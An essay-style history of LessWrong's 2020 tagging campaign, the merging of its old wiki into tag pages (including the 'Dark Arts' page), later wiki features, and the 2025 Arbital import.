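Two days into the campaign, a commenter on *PSA* told people to "just ask GPT to do the tagging". GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that summer, could continue almost any text. A team member thought the idea would probably work. When people prompted GPT-3 for new tags, the ones it generated included "Robotic Autonomy".

Another user prompted GPT-3 to extend the list of tags under Rationality. Some suggestions were plausible, such as "Counterfactuals" and "Affective Death Spirals", Yudkowsky's term for enthusiasm that feeds on itself. LessWrong now has a tag for the latter. GPT-3 also repeated tags already on the list, then produced long runs of variations such as "Solomonoff's Theory", "Solomonoff's Theory Quotes" and "Solomonoff's Prior Quotes". For the AI tags, the user included each tag's post count, and GPT-3 made up counts for its own suggestions,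 including eight posts for "Computational Psychosociology" and six for "Semi-HUMANs".

One commenter recommended asking the model for one tag at a time and shuffling the examples, because long outputs get worse as the model copies its own mistakes. Another preferred older statistical methods for finding topics in text, which could be tested against the volunteers' tags and adjusted until they found the same tags on their own.

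None of these experiments tested the original proposal. The users asked GPT-3 to invent tag names, but the campaign mostly needed existing tags applied to posts. A participant described a better test, which would give GPT-3 several tagged posts and have it complete the tags for a new one, but nobody seems to have tried it in that discussion. The team's serious concern was the choice of tags, since a model might label posts adequately without careful thought about which concepts LessWrong needed and how they fitted together.

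LessWrong introduced automatic tagging in January 2023. Jim Babcock built the tool behind the TagWrong account, which applies only the core tags, while people still decide which tags should exist. According to *LW Filter Tags*, the team was impressed by the tool's accuracy, though the announcement gives no error rate. The campaign's standard of one tag per post probably contributed to the shortage of training data for narrower tags, since a volunteer could add one tag without considering the others.

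Another account, Review Bot, has applied LessWrong's *Annual Review Market* tag to many posts. The tag relates to the site's yearly review of past posts, so it is more an administrative label than a judgement about a post's subject.

### Who does the work, and why

A commenter on the open call asked whether the campaign was needed, since most of the initial work seemed to be done and perhaps people could add missing tags as they noticed them. Someone replied that casual tagging produces several names for the same concept, vague descriptions and new tags that nobody applies to old posts. They had also looked into wikis and found that basically all the working ones relied on a small group of very dedicated editors. The commenter found this convincing.

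Volunteers had different reasons for tagging. Multicore was pleased to be able to contribute "without having to come up with brilliant original ideas". Demski argued that tagging also benefits the tagger, because it makes a favourite topic easier for others to discover and for the tagger to find again, and because a good description may have many readers. Demski mostly created tags for specialised topics, such as "Hansonian Pre-Rationality", which only someone who already knew the posts could put together. The team valued this but also wanted "dedicated ontologists", who would think about how all the concepts on the site fitted together.

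LessWrong had no regular way to reward this work. Ruby asked for ideas during the campaign, and users suggested karma, badges and a thank-you post. Ruby later publicly listed the people who had applied the most tags and those who had done the most to create and describe them. Each received a five-volume set of the best LessWrong posts of 2018. The team also held an online party on 30 August, which began with a conversation about intellectual progress between Habryka and Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology.

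The EA Forum, which shares much of LessWrong's code, tried larger rewards in spring 2021. *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun* (2021) announced a month of tagging and wiki editing, until 7 May, with at least a dozen prizes of $100 or more. Thirteen people won a total of $5,050, paid as donations to charities. Michael Aird received the largest prize, $2,000, for more than 500 tags and a lot of writing. Maria Shakhova, who had written only one comment on the site, applied more than 800 tags and won $750.

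The festival had much more success with tagging than with writing. Dozens of people tagged at least one post by someone else, and together they tagged every post with 25 karma or more and all but three of those with 20 to 24. In the first week of May users applied about 100 tags a day, roughly three times as many as in the first week of April. The rate then fell back to about its earlier level, which the organisers estimated would still be enough to give each new post three or four tags.

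Almost all the wiki edits came from three people, even with prizes on offer. One was Pablo Stafforini, who had a full-time grant to work on the wiki. He had studied other communities' wikis and found that they failed to thrive mainly because they lacked contributors.

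## How the old wiki was moved into the tag pages

Three weeks after volunteers finished tagging the archive, the team began to move LessWrong's old wiki into the tag pages. Ruby announced the move on 12 September 2020 and asked for volunteers again. A program could copy the pages, but people had to combine many of them with existing tag descriptions.

### What the old wiki held

Some of LessWrong's first users tried to build a wiki with TiddlyWiki, a lightweight program, but soon decided it was inadequate. In *Rationalist wiki, redux*, a user announced a replacement on Wikia, which hosted wikis using MediaWiki. The user wanted a store of definitions and links that would "create something lasting from the ephemerality of a blog".

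By 2020 the wiki had about 600 pages. Many explained terms from Yudkowsky's essays, such as "cached thought", an idea someone repeats without thinking it through. Others described people or listed blogs and podcasts. The wiki also had yearly summaries of articles, a chat log from April 2009, and chapter-by-chapter trigger warnings for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

The wiki still got about 2,000 page views a day, but it was much less active than the main site. A team member had earlier thought that its main use was to collect posts into sequences, which LessWrong 2.0 could do without a wiki. The team member conceded, though, that its decision theory page appeared on the first page of Google results.

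Once the pages were moved, LessWrong's own search would find them, and readers could comment on them, subscribe to them and preview them by hovering over a link. People who came to a definition from a search engine would be more likely to discover the rest of the site. The team also hoped that the text would stay up to date on a site that people visited every day. This was the least certain benefit, since the move brought more potential editors without giving anyone a new reason to edit.

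### New tags, merged pages and wiki-only pages

Ruby went through the old wiki by hand and recorded a decision about each page in a spreadsheet. The team imported 573 pages, totaling 266,000 words. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists each imported page under one of three headings.

| Route | Pages | What happened to the page | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | It became a tag that users can apply to posts | Cached Thought, Planning Fallacy, Superintelligence |
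| Merged | 111 | Its history and text went into a tag that already existed | Dark Arts, Groupthink, Logical Uncertainty |
| Wiki-only | 386 | It kept its text, but users can't apply it to posts | Nick Bostrom, List of Podcasts, Litany of Gendlin |

One of the 76 new tags was "Affective Death Spiral". GPT-3 had suggested it during the tagging campaign, when the old wiki already had a page for it.

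Two thirds of the pages became wiki-only. Ruby explained that a page's concept might not be notable enough, that it might overlap heavily with another concept, or that the page might not be about a concept at all. The chat log is a clear example of the last reason. The old wiki also had overlapping pages on "Aumann's Agreement Theorem" and "Aumann Agreement". Ruby merged the page on the theorem, a result about when rational people can disagree, with the existing tag and made the other page wiki-only.

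Overlap mattered because tags appear together, both on posts and in the search box for adding them. Ruby did not want a post to carry three to five nearly identical tags, or a tagger to have to choose between them. Ruby preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas, with links from its page to the others. The team had expressed the same preference for fewer, broader tags in the summer. Wiki-only pages made that preference easier to follow, because a narrow idea could keep its own explanation without becoming a tag.

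Some of the decisions are hard to explain by these criteria. "Timeless Decision Theory" became a tag, while "Updateless Decision Theory", a closely related proposal, became wiki-only. But administrators could easily reverse a decision, since a single checkbox determines whether a page is a tag or wiki-only. Ruby invited people to point out mistakes.

The team wanted to turn the old wiki off eventually, so it had to import anything substantive, "even if it is a strange fit for the new wiki". One such page is LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]*, a former introduction to the site, which now begins with a note that it is out of date. Its history still includes edits from 2014.

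A few dozen pages were not moved. One user noticed that "Adversarial process" was missing, although the narrower "Adversarial collaboration" had become a tag. Ruby saw no reason to have left it out, found no decision about it in the spreadsheet, and offered to import it. Another team member thought most of the remaining pages were unlikely to be imported, since some were "pretty random and low-quality", but promised to keep them accessible. A copy of the old wiki is still online at a separate address.

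### Merging the "Dark Arts" page

The 111 merged pages required the most work. The software placed the old page's revision history before the tag's but did not change the tag's current text. A volunteer then had to combine the two texts, choosing the better passage wherever they conflicted. For comparison, the editing page linked to the original on the old site and to the imported version.

"Dark Arts", a LessWrong term for manipulative techniques, is one example of this move. The old wiki's page, *Dark arts*, defined them as rhetorical techniques that exploit cognitive biases to make people accept beliefs irrationally. It also discussed "persuasion technology", mainly advertising and PowerPoint. The tag had only a short description, which defined them as techniques that violate ordinary standards.

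The table below lists the main revisions to LessWrong's *Dark Arts* page, with the number of characters each added and removed.

| Revision | Added | Removed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.24 | 10 | 1 | Last revision from the old wiki, a small edit to a list of posts |
| 1.1.0 | 411 | 3,053 | The tag's short description follows the old text |
| 1.3.0 | 34 | 0 | An editor adds a note that the definition is wrong |
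| 1.4.0 | 80 | 301 | A new definition mentions deception and manipulation, of others or oneself |
| 1.7.0 | 2,931 | 9 | The discussion of persuasion technology returns, and the definition becomes longer |
| 1.8.0 | 0 | 11 | An editor removes the claim that reasons unrelated to truth are "bad" |

Revision 1.1.0 looks as if someone deleted almost the whole page, though nobody did. The tag's history now followed the old wiki's, so the software was comparing the last text from the wiki with the first text from the tag.

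The repeated changes to the definition made sense because LessWrong previews a page's first paragraph when a reader hovers over a link to it. Ruby therefore asked volunteers to take particular care with the opening. The final opening kept the tag's idea that people can use the Dark Arts on themselves and restored the old wiki's point about cognitive biases.

Volunteers also repaired links, updated outdated pages and looked for posts to tag. When one of them asked about conventions, Ruby recommended removing links to posts from the text if the tag page already listed them, except for posts that introduced the term or explained it especially well. A writer's name should usually link to their LessWrong profile. Closely related pages belonged in a short list near the top, where readers would notice them, and outside links further down.

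### The text that seemed to disappear

One user objected that the merger had hidden a lot of the wiki's content, citing the discussion of persuasion technology in "Dark Arts" and a passage on online communities in "Groupthink". The user thought such long discussions did not suit a tag description and proposed moving them to new wiki-only pages, so that people who only wanted to know what a tag meant would not have to read them.

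Ruby replied that most of the missing text was absent because the merges were unfinished, and that the revision history wrongly made the cuts look intentional. Ruby also disagreed with the proposal, arguing that a tag page should be a wiki page however long it became, since the site cut off long texts behind a "Read More" link. At that point 75 of the 111 merges remained.

The pages' later histories support Ruby's explanation. The four paragraphs on persuasion technology returned to "Dark Arts" word for word. Ruby edited "Groupthink" on 1 October 2020, and the passage on "virtual community" is on that page too.

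But the user had a point that the texts fit together poorly. "Dark Arts" now has a careful modern definition, a quotation about self-deception as a productivity tool, and then a long complaint about bullet points. Ruby had asked volunteers to choose the better parts of each text, but on this page someone mostly pasted the old text below the new one. That preserved everything, which the team needed if it wanted to close the old site, but it did little to make the article coherent.

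### Finishing the import and naming the result

On 24 November 2020, a little over ten weeks after the first announcement, Ruby reported in *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* that the import was complete. Cleaning up after the automatic part had taken dozens of hours. Volunteers coordinated some of this work in a Slack group, which the team had set up for dedicated taggers and then opened to anyone who wanted to help.

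Users found the new arrangement confusing. One asked where the wiki was now, whether all its articles were under Concepts, and how to create a new page. Ruby had expected such questions and admitted that the situation was "slightly messy". The lack of a settled name for the combined system added to the confusion.

Ruby first called the pages "wiki-tags", but liked "twiki" when someone jokingly shortened the name. Commenters pointed out that a wiki program was already called TWiki, and they weren't sure how to pronounce it. One preferred "tagwiki" because readers could guess what it meant and Stack Exchange used "tag wiki" for something similar. "Twiki" also did worse in a poll, so Ruby chose "wiki-tag" for both the system and the individual pages, including those with no list of posts. The team has since dropped the hyphen. Ruby's *What's a Wikitag?* (2025) explains the idea using functional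 decision theory as an example, since a page that explains the theory might as well list the posts about it.

### Flags and the dashboard

Ruby first tracked the import in a spreadsheet. On 23 September 2020, *New Tagging Power Tools* (Ruby, 2020) announced its replacement, tag flags, which mark work still to be done on a page. Any user can set a flag and remove it once the work is finished. Administrators decide which flags exist, because Ruby wanted to keep the number manageable, at about five main flags and five to ten minor ones.

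The early flags were for import tasks such as merging. Ruby planned to replace them with general flags for pages that lacked a description, needed more posts or were out of date.

In the same announcement, the team dropped tag grades, about two months after introducing them. Flags were clearer for volunteers than grades because each one marked a specific job, but readers could no longer filter for the best pages.

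Flagged pages appeared on a new dashboard, later called the Wiki-Tag Dashboard. A volunteer could choose a flag, see every page that had it, and edit one there. A "next tag" button opened the next page on the list. The team placed each wiki-tag's discussion section below the text in the editor so that people could leave questions while they worked.

After the import, the team added long-term flags and filled some of their lists automatically. The dashboard also gained a list of the user's own tags, recent relevance votes, and a feed of new pages, edits and discussions. These tools were well designed for people already willing to do the work, but could do little for those who never opened the dashboard.

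### Votes and credit for edits

In June 2021 the team tried to give more people a reason to edit. Users could now vote on each edit to a wiki page, and the votes counted towards the editor's karma. Edits also began to appear on the page that lists all new posts by day, where people who weren't looking for wiki work might see them.

Each page gained a list of its contributors. The number beside each name was the karma that person had earned for edits to the page, plus the number of points their ordinary vote was worth. Hovering over a name highlighted the parts of the current text that person had written.

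Users could also vote on imported edits, and one was amused to be able to upvote an edit from twelve years earlier. Another went through two months of wiki activity to hand out karma. However, nobody could vote on the creation of a page. The dashboard added to the confusion by showing a new page with its latest text, even if the creator had left it blank.

The rewards did not solve the problem. In August 2023, Nathan Young wrote in *What wiki-editing features would make you use the LessWrong wiki more?* that the wiki was not as well used as it should be, and guessed that it lacked editors. Young cited Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing user, who had tried to explain what Nesov called "near-absent editor engagement". Nesov hypothesized that the wiki lacked standard editing features, which made it impractical to protect a page in detail and so gave people less reason to put effort into one. One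 commenter requested a quick way to undo someone else's edit.

Another contributor said they did not know which pages mattered to readers and, after improving one, rarely learned whether anyone had seen it. Karma for edits came almost entirely from people who looked at the dashboard or the activity feed on the front page. They suggested publishing view counts, promoting major rewrites to the front page, and having someone in authority mark about 20 neglected pages as high priority.

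Both explanations could be true, but the second seems more important because view counts could help people decide that a page is worth the effort, while an undo button protects work they have already decided to do. The contributor also proposed an event or bounty, though prizes had attracted few wiki editors on the EA Forum.

### Gwern's proposal for personal entries

In March 2024 Habryka discussed the wiki with Gwern, a writer whose website consists largely of long essays that Gwern keeps revising. Habryka wanted LessWrong to have more writing like this, which serves as a stable reference instead of being read only in the week it is posted. Habryka thought the site had "a pretty good wiki system" for tags, but it had never let people create personal wiki pages because there was no obvious place for readers to find them.

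Gwern, in *Proposal* (2024), argued that the wiki suited this community poorly because people contribute to LessWrong largely for personal reasons, and writing an anonymous account that everyone can agree on is not very rewarding. But Gwern also knew of no wiki that had really succeeded by letting everyone write their own version instead of sharing a consensus one, since there were usually too few editors to maintain several versions of a page.

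Gwern suggested that each page have a shared entry that anyone could edit, followed by personal entries that only their authors could change. Users could use their personal entries to criticise the shared text, collect links or think aloud. If a personal entry became widely accepted, someone could copy it into the shared one. Gwern hoped that people would gradually start writing for the wiki this way, without committing to a large project.

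Habryka's main objection was that people who write about ideas disagree on how to divide up their subject, and part of the appeal of a personal wiki is being able to choose the divisions. Wikis about video games do well, in Habryka's view, because programmers have already divided each game into enemies, levels and attack patterns, and editors only need to follow those divisions.

Gwern replied that a personal entry would not need a shared entry above it, so writers could divide a subject however they liked. This answers the technical objection but leaves open how readers would navigate dozens of private vocabularies. Gwern accepted that administrators would sometimes have to tidy up.

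### Arbital and the opening of wiki-only pages

Habryka had also said that Arbital was "slowly rotting away" and that importing it might be a good time for a last attempt to get people to write for the wiki. Work on Arbital had ended in 2017, and by the time of the move nobody could register or log in. The LessWrong team imported its public pages in early 2025 with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.

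According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about AI alignment. That is nearly as much text as the whole 2020 import of the old wiki. Because much of Arbital was in one person's voice, whereas the old wiki was mostly short entries by many people, the team set a higher bar for changes to Arbital's better pages.

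Imported pages kept their authors and dates. LessWrong now hosts *Arbital as single conversational locus*, an essay by alexei and Eric B last updated in December 2016. In it, they agree with Anna Salamon that LessWrong's decline had left the community without a common place to talk, and offer Arbital as that place.

The team changed the wiki considerably to make room for Arbital:

- **Wiki-only pages.** Any user could now create one. Until then LessWrong had used them mainly for imports from the old wiki.
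- **Lenses.** A page could have several tabs, each with a different treatment of the same subject.
- **Summaries.** Editors could write the hover preview separately, so the opening paragraph no longer had to serve as one.
- **Red links.** A link to a page that did not exist yet appeared in red, to show that someone still needed to write it.

The team replaced votes on individual edits with "likes" for whole pages and lenses. It said edit votes were meant to reward good contributions, but this "didn't quite work out". Edit votes also gave readers no way to tell how good a page was. A like has the weight of the user's strong vote and helps determine the order of the Concepts page, but it does not affect anyone's karma. The site ranks each page by the highest score among the page and its lenses, so a page with 30 points and a lens with 50 ranks above a page whose highest score is 40.

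One commenter noticed that this system ranked "Rationality Quotes" low because the page had no likes, even though it had 136 tagged posts. A team member replied that people could like the page if they thought it deserved more attention, and that most of the existing likes came from the team member and a colleague, Ben Pace.

Lenses addressed part of the problem Gwern had described. Someone who thinks they can explain a topic better would usually have to rewrite the existing page, and its previous author may want the old text back. With lenses, they can add their own version, which can become the main one if readers prefer it. A commenter who explained this design added that it would matter only once the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?" was solved. Gwern's warning about too few editors for parallel versions also applies to lenses.

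### Editing in recent years

Tagging has continued on some pages where writing has stopped. The text of LessWrong's *Dark Arts* page hasn't changed since 24 November 2021, but users have added posts from every year since, up to February 2026. The tagged posts include an October 2025 case study of how AI manipulates people, while the page's discussion of persuasion technology is still largely about PowerPoint. The difference is easy to understand, since an author who tags a new post may gain readers for it, while nobody in particular benefits from revising an old definition. However, a single page can't show how active the wiki is as a whole, and a good definition may not need frequent changes.
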